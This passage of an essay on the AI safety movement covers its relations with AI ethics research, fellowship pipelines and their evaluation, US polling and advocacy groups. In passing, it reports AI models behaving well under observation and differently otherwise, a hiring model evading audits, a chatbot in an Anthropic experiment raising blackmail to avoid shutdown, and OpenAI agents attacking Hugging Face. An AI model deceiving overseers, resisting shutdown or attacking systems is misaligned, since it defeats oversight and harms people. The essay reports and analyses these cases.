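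An argument about AI can't be refuted just by pointing out who paid for it, because research funded by wealthy donors can still be correct. AI ethics has wealthy donors too, and Gebru's institute began in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations including Ford and MacArthur.

The charge is stronger when it concerns which questions researchers get to ask. A field that relies on a few donors to pay for staff, conferences and fellowships will tend to study what those donors care about. Some critics of existential risk studies feared for their funding, as described earlier, which is some evidence that this reliance also discourages dissent.

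Safety researchers, in turn, make what Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, that demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" are often too vague for an engineer to build into a model. This criticism is fair for some ethics papers, but not for the facial-recognition work, which gave each company an error rate to reduce.

Some organisations reject the choice between the two camps. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which says it takes both current and long-term risks seriously. The group wants the debate to focus on accountability rather than AGI. An AI safety advocate could work with such a group without first settling how likely extinction is.

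### Why safety research seldom involves people

Many questions in AI safety are partly about human behaviour. For example, debate between two AI systems is useful for supervision only if a human judge can tell which one is right, and researchers have to study people as well as models to find that out. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) investigates why such studies are rare.

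One study surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, mostly recruited through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and interviewed 17 of them. Among those surveyed, 32 did technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work (research on AI together with the people and institutions around it), 25 worked on governance, and 10 worked on philosophy or ethical theory. The survey asked how often they did research with human participants, how much they would like to, and what stood in their way. It also described four risks and asked how useful different methods would be for studying each.

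Researchers in every discipline valued human research more than they practised it. Technical researchers preferred it less strongly than sociotechnical researchers did. According to the study's statistical model, sociotechnical researchers rated human methods about 0.4 points more useful than other methods on a five-point scale for the human extinction scenario, while technical researchers rated the two almost equally.

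Participants rated the barriers from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact). Lack of time was the biggest, at an average of 2.6. The table compares some of the others.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical | All disciplines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
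| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Both groups are short of money and study participants, but technical researchers also struggle to design human studies and get them approved. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another lost a grant and had to abandon a study of people working with AI that would have cost about $300,000.

Status also matters, at least to some researchers. A doctoral student whose supervisor cared only about benchmarks planned to "shoehorn in" the questions the student thought important. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided human studies because she feared colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research".

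The sample probably makes the field look more open to other disciplines than it is, since people who attend a conference on both safety and ethics are presumably more open than those who stay away. It also included few people from industry (seven of 93). The researchers acknowledge that people sceptical of human studies may be underrepresented, especially in the interviews.

The study suggests that, besides being persuaded to care about AI safety, social scientists would also need budgets that cover participants, supervisors who value their methods, and a say in the research question before a technical team has fixed it. Bo and colleagues warn against "human-washing", which means adding a few human subjects to make a study look valid. Social scientists can do little to prevent this if their only job is to recruit volunteers for an experiment that others have already designed.

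Participants disagreed less about the risks themselves, and their ratings of risk did not differ significantly by discipline. In all disciplines, they tended to rate both biased decisions and human extinction as high risks, but considered bias far more likely to have appeared already. The sample was small and self-selected, so this is weak evidence about either field as a whole, but it does show that not everyone who studies society dismisses the risk of extinction.

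### Should "AI safety" mean all harm prevention?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly, as all research aimed at reducing harm from AI. They argue that narrower definitions, which cover only catastrophes or only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, separate problems that share causes. For instance, a language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training data contained both.

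If a hiring tool rejects qualified women more often than equally qualified men, research to correct it counts as AI safety under the broad definition but not under the catastrophic one. A rejected applicant may also want an explanation, a chance to appeal or compensation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on such remedies aims mainly at justice rather than harm reduction, so much of it falls outside even their broad definition. An ethics researcher who joined a broader AI safety field might still find part of her work left out.

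Another example is a model that behaves well when its overseers are watching and pursues a different goal when they are not. Both definitions cover research on this if the model is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. If it only screens job applications, the catastrophic definition covers the research only if someone can show that the lessons apply to more dangerous systems. The two examples could be one system, because a hiring model might learn to treat men and women equally during an audit and discriminate afterwards. An ethics researcher would know which groups to compare, and a safety researcher would know how to check whether the model can recognise a test.

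Under the broad definition, people can join without accepting a forecast about extinction, which is an advantage for recruitment. The definition would bring in people who already know how to audit companies and work with affected communities. It might also make studies that belong to both fields, like the hiring audit, easier to publish and fund.

The main worry is that a larger field would neglect work on catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that such work would still come first if it prevented more harm than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not prevent more. Many safety researchers dispute this. The answer also depends on a broad field choosing projects by how much harm they prevent, but funders may prefer harms that are easy to measure, and nobody can measure how much a project has done to prevent extinction.

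A broad label could also help companies mislead. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that a company could focus on future catastrophes so that it can talk about safety while resisting regulation. But under their broad definition, a company could count its filters for offensive language as safety work while neglecting control of its most capable models.

Ethics researchers may have their own reasons to refuse the label. They built their conferences and reputation without the AI safety movement, and might see a merger as a takeover by a better-funded group. The broad definition therefore seems best for coalitions and legislation, where having more supporters helps. Grants and job advertisements could still name the specific harm they address, so that both sides' work stays visible.

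### Aims in common

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want outsiders to be able to examine AI systems and hold their makers responsible, but they have more often campaigned separately than together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found the same pattern in research. Of the 38 safety papers that tried to connect the two fields, 13 discussed public oversight, such as auditing and incident reporting. Only one of the 21 ethics papers that tried to connect them did, even though AI ethics researchers have long worked on audits.

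Their clearest shared success was in Europe. While the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, AI ethics researchers and the Future of Life Institute separately urged it to regulate general-purpose models as well as particular uses of AI. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of such models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to assess risks and report serious incidents. Those duties began to apply in August 2025.

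In 2025, US civil rights organisations and AI safety groups both opposed a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Child-safety campaigners and state officials also opposed it, so the two fields were only part of a much wider coalition. The vote preserved existing state laws but added no new ones.

Other efforts have disappointed both sides. In February 2025, the European Commission announced plans to withdraw a proposed directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. Whistleblower protection should appeal to both fields, since each has seen companies try to restrict what employees say. Senator Grassley's whistleblower bill is still pending.

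Even a law can achieve little without enforcement. In 2023 New York City began requiring employers to publish yearly bias audits of their automated hiring software. Lucas Wright and colleagues looked at 391 employers soon afterwards and found that only 18 had posted the results. The law left employers so much discretion over whether it applied to them that the researchers couldn't tell how many were breaking it. Safety advocates who want audits of frontier models could learn from this to specify who must be audited and who will check compliance.

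### What they would bring as allies

AI ethics and HCI researchers understand better than most others in computing how deployed systems affect people. Most are deeply concerned about AI, but chiefly about harms that people already suffer. Fewer work on training advanced models or on how such models might evade control, and those who dismiss the risk of extinction may see little reason to start.

Researchers in AI ethics and human-computer interaction have more experience than other computing communities in pressuring companies and governments. They have embarrassed companies into fixing their systems and helped to win local bans, usually by testing products that outsiders could buy. This method works less well on unreleased frontier models.

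These researchers' record makes them credible with civil rights organisations and others who distrust technology companies, but it carries less weight with politicians who regard research on bias as partisan. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants for work on diversity and misinformation, so researchers who depend on public money now have a reason to be cautious.

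University researchers are fairly free to speak, but those inside companies are not. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She has since become one of the industry's best-known critics and, according to Fakti.bg, won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026. She also had foundation funding for a new institute, which most people who lose a job over their research can't expect.

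AI safety advocates are more likely to win these researchers' help by offering a fair exchange than by trying to convert them. For example, advocates could back a campaign for an appeal process in automated hiring and in return ask for help with independent testing of frontier models.

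## How courses, fellowships and grants could reach more people

Most programmes that bring people into AI safety recruit individuals, whatever their profession. A newcomer takes an introductory course, competes for a fellowship and then looks for a job. Charitable grants pay for much of the teaching. The programmes publish a good deal about who takes part, but much less about whether it changed what they did afterwards.

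### From first contact to a job

Newcomers often hear about a course from someone they know. Jones (2024), in *Systems and processes retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, reviewed a course run by BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety and biosecurity online. Most participants came through referrals, and paid advertisements performed poorly. ARENA, a training programme in London, advertises mainly on the 80,000 Hours job board, through established AI safety channels and to its own mailing list, because it wants applicants who already know something about the subject. An engineer whose friends have never mentioned AI safety is less likely to hear of either programme.

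Most BlueDot Impact students start with *AGI Strategy*, a free online course that takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. BlueDot claims more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programmes in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found that BlueDot does not define an impactful role, give the number of graduates or explain its method. Many participants also drop out. In a BlueDot course that began in June 2024, 67% of participants attended the eighth session and half completed a project (Jones, 2024, *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*).

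Someone who wants to do technical work might then apply to ARENA, a five-week, full-time program that teaches people to build, study and test AI models. The next step could be MATS, a 12-week fellowship in Berkeley or London in which each fellow does research under a mentor. MATS offers housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 of computing.

| Programme | Intake | Share offered a place | Cost per person | Outcome |
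|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot alignment course, 2022 | 450 applied, 342 offers | 76% | About £440 | 123 later worked roughly full-time on AI safety, up from 18 |
| ARENA, May to June 2026 | 571 applied, 27 started | 5 to 6% | No published figure | 6 of the 26 who finished had jobs in AI safety lined up |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 2,203 applied, 126 offers | 5.7% | At least $27,000 | 80% of alumni from before 2025 work in AI safety or security |
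| MATS applicants who chose policy and strategy | 445 applied, 17 offers | 3.8% | At least $27,000 | Not reported separately |

Each programme measured its own results. The BlueDot row comes from BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, the most detailed account of what its students did after the course. The MATS intake comes from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, and the $27,000 covers the stipend and computing but not housing, offices or staff.

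Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes a grant of £817,200 for ARENA, which is the closest available figure for the programme's cost. If the grant paid for three rounds of about 28 people, each place cost just under £10,000.

Employers had confirmed all six jobs for ARENA participants before the course began. ARENA reports that six more participants were in hiring processes, two as a direct result of attending. Eight of the 26 participants were already doing AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived.

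The 80% figure for MATS comes from a recruitment notice. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and got 123 replies, but it warns that engaged and successful people are more likely to answer, and it treats the results as an upper bound. An earlier group did less well. According to MATS, 61% of the fellows who stayed on for an extension in 2024 were working full-time on AI safety within five months, and 17% had found no job.

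Recruits who prefer policy can apply to the Talos Fellowship, which focuses on placing people in jobs. It claims to have placed 58 of 83 alumni (70%), but Thomas-Walters found that figure only in an appeal for donations. Recruits can also apply to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose fellows mostly do research. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay examined the profiles of 647 people from nine fellowships, including these two and MATS, and estimated that about 80% still worked in AI safety. He had no formal definition of AI safety work and relied partly on his own judgement, so he calls the result directional.

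### Why raw outcomes mislead

These figures are misleading because they include people who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose a course for 100 people costs $100,000 and 37 of them later work in AI safety. The cost appears to be about $2,700 for each person who entered the field. But if 25 of the 37 would have entered it without the course, the course added only 12 people, at about $8,300 each.

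The cost per person added to the field could be even higher. If six of the 12 took jobs that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled, the course added only six people, at about $16,700 each. Thomas-Walters points out that none of the 17 programmes has published anything on how often this happens, which would require asking employers.

BlueDot Impact's 2022 course cost about £150,000, or £440 for each of 342 people. That is roughly £1,200 for each of the 123 who later worked in the field. However, 18 of those 123 already worked in it, and another 85 had said when they applied that they wanted to work on AI safety. BlueDot claims only to have helped those 85 get there faster and do better work. Dividing the full cost among the remaining 20 people gives about £7,500 each.

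Even the figure of 20 is a judgement. BlueDot says in one place that most of them would not be in the field without the course, and in another that none of them would. The number could be too low, because people who intend to change careers often don't, and the course may have made the difference for some of the 85. It could also be too high, because ChatGPT came out in the same year as the course, and many people became interested in AI safety without taking any course.

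MATS has a similar problem. In an earlier survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but only 46% of alumni replied. Of the respondents, 30% also said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway, in which case the results partly reflect how well MATS selects participants.

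Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. That is a reasonable goal if advanced AI is only a few years away. But it calls for a different measure, how many months sooner fellows start those careers because of MATS, and fellows can only guess at that.

### Comparing people who just got in with people who just missed

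None of the 17 programmes in the audit has published a comparison with people who did not take part. The closest study Thomas-Walters found, a 2024 survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh, compared people who attended effective altruism conferences with people who did not.

She proposes regression discontinuity, a method economists use when an organisation scores applicants and admits those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be nearly the same, so a later difference between them is probably due to the programme.

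In another invented case, a fellowship admits everyone who scores at least 70. Of the 40 people who scored 70 to 72, 24 work in AI safety 18 months later. Of the 40 who scored 67 to 69, 18 do. The comparison suggests that the fellowship raised its fellows' chances of working in AI safety by only 15 percentage points, though it could advertise a success rate of 60%.

The programmes already hold most of the data. MATS put 63 people on a waiting list in 2026, and researchers could look up what those people did next without surveying them. Each programme is small, so several would have to combine their results, and applicants might need to consent to this use of their scores. The comparison would also understate what fellowships achieve in general, because many people rejected by one programme join another. In Clay's data, 21.5% of alumni had done more than one fellowship.

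Programs could also pick at random among strong applicants. Kidd resists this because he thinks AGI is only a few years away and that accepting slightly weaker fellows could do real harm. MATS's own data weaken this objection. MATS (2026) found that what applicants submit explains only 8% to 34% of the differences in mentors' later ratings, depending on the year. A coding test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. Mentors rate only the people MATS admits, so these data can't show that rejected applicants would have done as well. But if MATS can barely rank its own fellows in advance, choosing at random among applicants with nearly equal scores would do little harm.

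AI Safety Camp, perhaps the programme with the least money, has gone furthest in evaluating its results. It runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and it commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. The assessors estimated that 5 to 10% of participants became AI safety researchers who would not otherwise have done so, at a cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. They had no comparison group either, and they acknowledged that the camp attracts people who are already interested. Kidd thinks the camp paid for the assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to.

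### The funder's case

Coefficient Giving's capacity-building (field-building) team, which funds many of these programmes, says it gave away over $150 million in 2025. Its 11 staff make up about a third of the funder's AI grant-making staff.

The team's basic argument is that recruitment multiplies effort, because a researcher who spends a few weeks persuading an equally talented friend to make a career in AI safety adds a whole career to the field. This works only if such friends are fairly easy to persuade, which the team believes its surveys show. The team itself ran the 2023 survey that found student groups so influential, and 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation the team had funded among their main influences. Individual accounts also support the argument, such as Marius Hobbhahn's statement that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS.

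The team acknowledges that it found some respondents through organisations that do this kind of recruiting, that respondents knew who was running the survey, and that the answers mostly describe 2020 to 2022. A larger problem is that it surveyed people who already worked on these risks or seemed likely to. If 1,000 students join a university group and 20 end up in AI safety, a survey of the 20 will make the group look very influential but give the funder no information about the other 980. The survey is therefore good evidence that courses and groups are a common way into the field, but poor evidence of how often they work.

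According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times without publishing the results. He argues that the funder's staff understand AI safety better than most outside evaluators would. Others in the discussion replied that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring a programme's effect. Publishing the investigations would help settle the matter by letting outsiders check the reasoning.

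Even so, the grants could be much less effective than estimated and still be worth making. If BlueDot added one person to the field for every £7,500, or AI Safety Camp one for every $30,000, each person cost less than most researchers earn in a year, and some of them will stay for decades. But the grants achieve little if the people they add can't find useful work.

### Researchers, advocates and managers

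Many people think the talent pipeline is "over-optimized for researchers", according to guneyulasturker, a forum user who plans to start a field-building organisation for AI welfare. The MATS figures fit this view. Of the applicants who chose its empirical research track, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 3.8% of those who chose policy and strategy. Policy applicants were more likely to reach the last stage (45% against 38%) but much less likely to get an offer once they did. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests a shortage of places with policy mentors rather than of good policy applicants.

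In a review of the field that Thomas-Walters describes, Weronika Żurek finds too few senior mentors, experienced operators, grant-makers and people who build organisations. Few of these roles suit someone who has just finished a research fellowship.

Defenders can point to some exceptions. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* is for people who want careers outside research. Past fellows have organised events, managed policy engagement and planned communications for a new organisation. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to journalists, writers and other creators. Coefficient Giving's team accepts part of the complaint, since it thinks many people now joining technical and policy organisations would do more good by founding or running recruitment programmes.

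That would produce more managers, but not more people who can run a campaign or organise a workplace. GovAI's applied track comes closest, but it prepares people for professional policy work. An engineer who wants to persuade her colleagues to sign a petition would learn little about how from ARENA or MATS.

### More applicants than posts

Żurek estimates that fellowships will have 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Dewi Erwan, the head of BlueDot Impact, puts the number of people working full-time on "trying to make AI go well" at two to three thousand. If both estimates are roughly right, fellowships will produce about as many graduates in one year as there are people working full-time in the field, though some people will do more than one fellowship and others already have jobs.

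Competition is also hard on participants. About a quarter of applicants to MATS in summer 2026 had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes an applicant who got a place after being rejected by two other fellowships and eight of the nine listed MATS mentor groups. Some people who finished introductory courses a few years ago felt misled because they had expected a series of courses to make them researchers, but found no next step.

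Erwan nonetheless calls talent the bottleneck for AI safety. He and Żurek could both be right, because an organisation can reject hundreds of junior applicants and still fail to find a research director. New organisations also create jobs, and MATS says 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have co-founded AI safety start-ups. But founders need grants too, so the number of jobs still depends largely on donors.

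Organisers could do more for the people they turn away. When a programme accepts only about 5% of applicants, most of the newcomers it deals with are people it rejects. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* offers template letters that direct people to other opportunities and ways to improve their skills. A cybersecurity specialist who gets a useful reply might still raise AI safety at work.

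### Conviction and understanding

Recruiters want people who will stay in the field, so they have a reason to prefer those who are already convinced. This can lead them to reward people for believing a conclusion more than for understanding the arguments for it.

Many people who run student groups are not experts in AI. Since at least 2022, some organisers have worried that these group leaders may repeat an argument because it is persuasive, without knowing the standard objections. For instance, they may say that researchers see a real chance of catastrophe but leave out how widely those researchers disagree. In a reading group, a newcomer who has only skimmed the texts can easily go along with the leader. She then believes the conclusion but can't defend it to a sceptical colleague, which makes her a poor advocate.

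Selection can add to the problem. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes how MATS asked applicants in 2026 to rank AI risks, then scored each ranking from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference ordering. MATS later judged this "a cheap, effective screen", though not one to trust blindly. The screen is effective at predicting which applicants mentors will want. But an applicant with a good argument for a different order might score lower than one who has memorised the usual view.

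Programmes have a legitimate reason to ask about motives, because the skills they teach are just as useful for making AI more powerful. ARENA says it looks for people who are likely to work on safety instead. Clay estimated that about 30 of his 647 alumni (4.5%) were working at frontier companies outside their safety teams. That share might be higher if a programme ignored motives.

A programme could test motives and reasoning separately. It could give applicants a short, flawed argument about AI risk, ask them to find the flaw, and give full marks to anyone who defends an unpopular answer well. Reading group organisers have suggested that people read the texts during the meeting, then one person summarises the argument and another attacks it. They also recommend inviting disagreement and not treating conversations as attempts to persuade.

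ARENA reports that participants' confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. Programmes could also record whether participants can state the best objection to their own view, to learn whether their understanding has grown.

### Wider ways in

In nearly all these figures, a recruit counts as a success only if she takes a job in AI safety. That excludes an engineer who finishes a course, stays in her job at a bank and argues for strict limits on what AI agents can do there. She may be a better recruit for advocacy than someone who changes jobs, because she keeps the colleagues and standing that give her influence, and no donor has to pay her salary.

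Part-time courses suit people like her, and at least one has published detailed results. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met every Saturday for 14 weeks. They worked in pairs through part of ARENA's curriculum, with help from a remote teaching assistant, and finished with a project.

According to TARA's *Widening AI safety's talent pipeline*, 46 people applied to the course, 21 got places and 19 finished. Participants estimated, on average, that they had a 42% chance of completing the material alone. By the time of the report, three had part-time roles in AI safety and one had accepted a place on a research programme. The course cost 899 Australian dollars per participant, but only because volunteers ran it and the venues were free. TARA collected these results itself and had no comparison group. Still, a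 90% completion rate is impressive for people who were also working or studying, and a refundable deposit of 150 dollars may have helped.

Mid-career professionals need an income as well as a timetable that fits. BlueDot offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to enter the field, but reports no results for these grants. ARENA used to attract many mid-career software engineers, but of the 26 people who finished in June 2026, only one was working as a software engineer when the course began, and eight were doctoral students. Coefficient Giving says it would like to fund programmes for mid-career professionals in the San Francisco Bay Area.

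Material for a single profession is cheap to produce, and machine-learning researchers have said they prefer material written for them. BlueDot Impact's guide for software engineers explains how they can speed up experiments, fix unreliable tests and improve researchers' tools without knowing much about machine learning. The guide reports no results. BlueDot wrote it for graduates of its own technical course, so it helps engineers who are already interested but does little to reach others. All its suggestions are about supporting research. A guide for engineers who plan to stay in their current jobs might instead explain what to ask an AI supplier or how to object to an unsafe release.

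Short residential courses have spread beyond the United States and Britain. ML4Good (2026) announced free camps of about 20 people each in France and the UK, some technical and some on governance, and planned one in East Asia. A camp can introduce people to the subject in just over a week, but participants also need colleagues nearby when they get home. TARA's weekly meetings let participants get to know others in their own city.

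Courses may also need different content in different places. *Completing the BlueDot AGI Strategy course* reports that many discussions assume strong institutions and reliable infrastructure, which much of the world lacks. A local group could start from the regulators and employers its members deal with.

The least developed route is through the conferences that people in computing already attend and the professional bodies they belong to. MATS advertised its 2026 fellowship on a mailing list for language researchers, but its published figures don't show how many applicants came from the list. BlueDot's experience suggests that a recommendation from a colleague works better than an advertisement, so a talk by a respected member of the profession might recruit more people than a notice from an unfamiliar charity.

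Professional bodies could also reach people who aren't already concerned about AI and would never apply for a fellowship. Many security certificates, for example, require their holders to keep studying, and a one-day course on containing AI agents could count towards that requirement. The organisers could offer the course first to a randomly chosen half of those who sign up, then ask everyone six months later whether they have changed anything at work. Comparing the two groups would be one of the first fair tests of an AI safety training programme, and more changes among those who had taken the course would suggest that it worked.

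## The public, lawmakers and officials

Training programmes recruit one person at a time, mostly for research jobs. A campaign for a law needs voters who support it, legislators who will propose it and officials who can enforce it, and few of those people work in computing. Many of them already want stricter rules for AI. Advocates disagree about whether to turn that support into a mass movement or keep working quietly through experts.

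### What Americans tell pollsters

AP-NORC (2026), the polling centre of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 American adults in late September 2026. Asked about the pace of AI development, 64% said it was "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

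Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of respondents chose "too quickly" even though they could answer "not sure", which 16% did. The first result therefore does not depend on pushing undecided people to choose.

Most Americans also want the government to act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. In May, 77% of 1,002 registered voters called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent, according to Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026). When they had to choose a priority for regulation, 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. Republicans (77%) were almost as likely as Democrats (83%) to put protection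 first.

Poll questions that mention a trade-off are more informative, because it is easy to agree that safety is good. In September, Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults about independent safety standards, and 86% supported them even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

A survey of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that Americans wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A government could do both only if China slowed down too. Yet voters in Fox News' May poll split almost evenly over whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Six in ten Democrats favoured coordination, while six in ten Republicans opposed it. The international cooperation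 that the "Pacing the Frontier" letter requested is therefore much more divisive than regulation at home.

Voters disagree about who should be in charge of AI. In a December 2025 poll, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments and 24% Congress. Most Americans also doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*.

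People can want AI under human control without fearing extinction most. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Asked which worries them more, voters lean towards economic disruption over AI escaping human control, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI*. Similarly, many AI researchers accepted that catastrophe was possible, but few ranked it as their top concern.

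### How much voters care

People can strongly support a rule without basing their vote on it. EconoTimes, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) report four measures of how much AI mattered in the November 2026 midterm elections.

| Survey | What people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 8–12 October (1,119 adults) | Which issues were among the most important to their vote | 35% included AI and 85% the economy |
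| Gallup, 1–19 October (registered voters) | How important an issue was to their vote for Congress | 30% called data-centre construction extremely important |
| CBS News exit poll, November | How much data centres affected their vote | Over half called them a major factor |
| Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% named AI |

The results differ so much mainly because the surveys asked different questions. In the AP-NORC poll, the shares for the top four issues and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent must have chosen more than three issues. Cygnal seems to have asked for only the most important one. Someone who voted on the cost of living and also disliked AI would count towards AI's share in the AP-NORC poll but not in Cygnal's. The other two surveys asked about data centres, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills.

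Voters' predictions about their own behaviour are weaker evidence still. In December 2025 the campaign group Demand Progress published a poll of 2,257 likely voters. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports that 61% of Democrats in that poll said they would be less likely to support a Democratic member of Congress who voted to stop states regulating AI. The question covered only this issue, but in an election voters weigh it against everything else they know about the candidates.

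Opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the issue, Mills reports. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Support for the restrictions differed little between Democratic and Republican areas, according to Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily.

The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules, which are fair reasons to be cautious about the count. The libertarian think tank opposes a national ban on data centres but thinks local communities should decide.

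These votes are a poor measure of support for AI safety. Voters complained about electricity, water and the environment, and people in focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Rejecting a data centre also doesn't make AI models safer, because the company can build elsewhere.

Overall, the polls show that legislators could regulate AI without angering many voters, but that few would punish them for doing nothing. A small group that cares a great deal, such as an industry or a well-organised campaign, can therefore have influence far out of proportion to its size.

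### Working inside or outside

For most of its history, the AI safety movement has tried to persuade decision-makers. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits this inside approach with several results. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required transparency from AI developers. Britain created a government institute that hired technical staff from leading companies to test models. Safety advocates working in European regulatory bodies pushed for the testing and transparency rules in the EU's AI Act. Researchers inside companies obtained computing power for alignment research.

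Many of these gains were fragile. President Trump rescinded Biden's order, and in July 2026 the EU postponed some of the AI Act's duties, according to The National Law Review. A few well-placed people can get a policy adopted without building any group of voters who would object to losing it.

Campaigners hope that politicians who hear from many constituents will find it harder to drop a rule when an industry lobbies against it. The AI industry has the money to lobby hard. Leading the Future, a network of political funds, started in August 2025 and said it had about $100 million behind it. Its supporters include Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, as well as investors. But Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that pro-AI funds struggled to turn their spending into victories.

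### PauseAI, ControlAI and paid videos

PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants governments to agree to halt the training of the most powerful general AI systems until developers can show that these systems are safe. Its American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI if they accept that solution, and it forbids illegal activity.

PauseAI's protests have been small. Holly Elmore, who leads the American branch, said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". She also spoke at Stop the AI Race, a separate protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026. According to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people took part.

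PauseAI has had more success getting signatures from legislators, though no government has adopted a pause. In August 2025 it released a letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a safety pledge by publishing too little about its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, as TIME reported in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

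The March protesters wanted chief executives to promise to pause if every other company did. Several chief executives endorsed a slower pace in September, but there is no good reason to credit the protest, because by then OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and more than a thousand of the companies' employees had signed a letter.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, asks for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems and opposes the development of superintelligence. It briefs legislators privately and pays for videos aimed at the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reported in April 2026 that the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had received a combined total of just over 8,000 views. One paid collaboration with an established creator received 1.6 million.

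Other organisations also pay online creators. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators, seven of them women, for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their work in that time was about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, makes videos about AI and work for an audience that is about 70% women, many of them from the African diaspora. Few AI safety researchers could reach those viewers themselves.

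View counts measure how many times people started a video, not whether anyone changed their mind or contacted a legislator. Hank Green, whose SciShow channel made an episode sponsored by ControlAI, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it is "silly to think AI would kill us". Viewers could likewise watch the episode without accepting its sponsor's main fear. Sponsors could run a randomised trial to find out whether their videos change minds.

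Competition for viewers also rewards exaggeration. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot raised the possibility of blackmailing someone to avoid being switched off. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. It then received 10 million views. But a viewer who later reads the paper may feel misled about the experiment's main subject and trust the next warning less.

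### The threat and the attacks

In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an activist allegedly made a threat. Reports described him as a senior member of Stop AI, a group that opposes superintelligence. Stop AI and PauseAI both publicly condemned violence.

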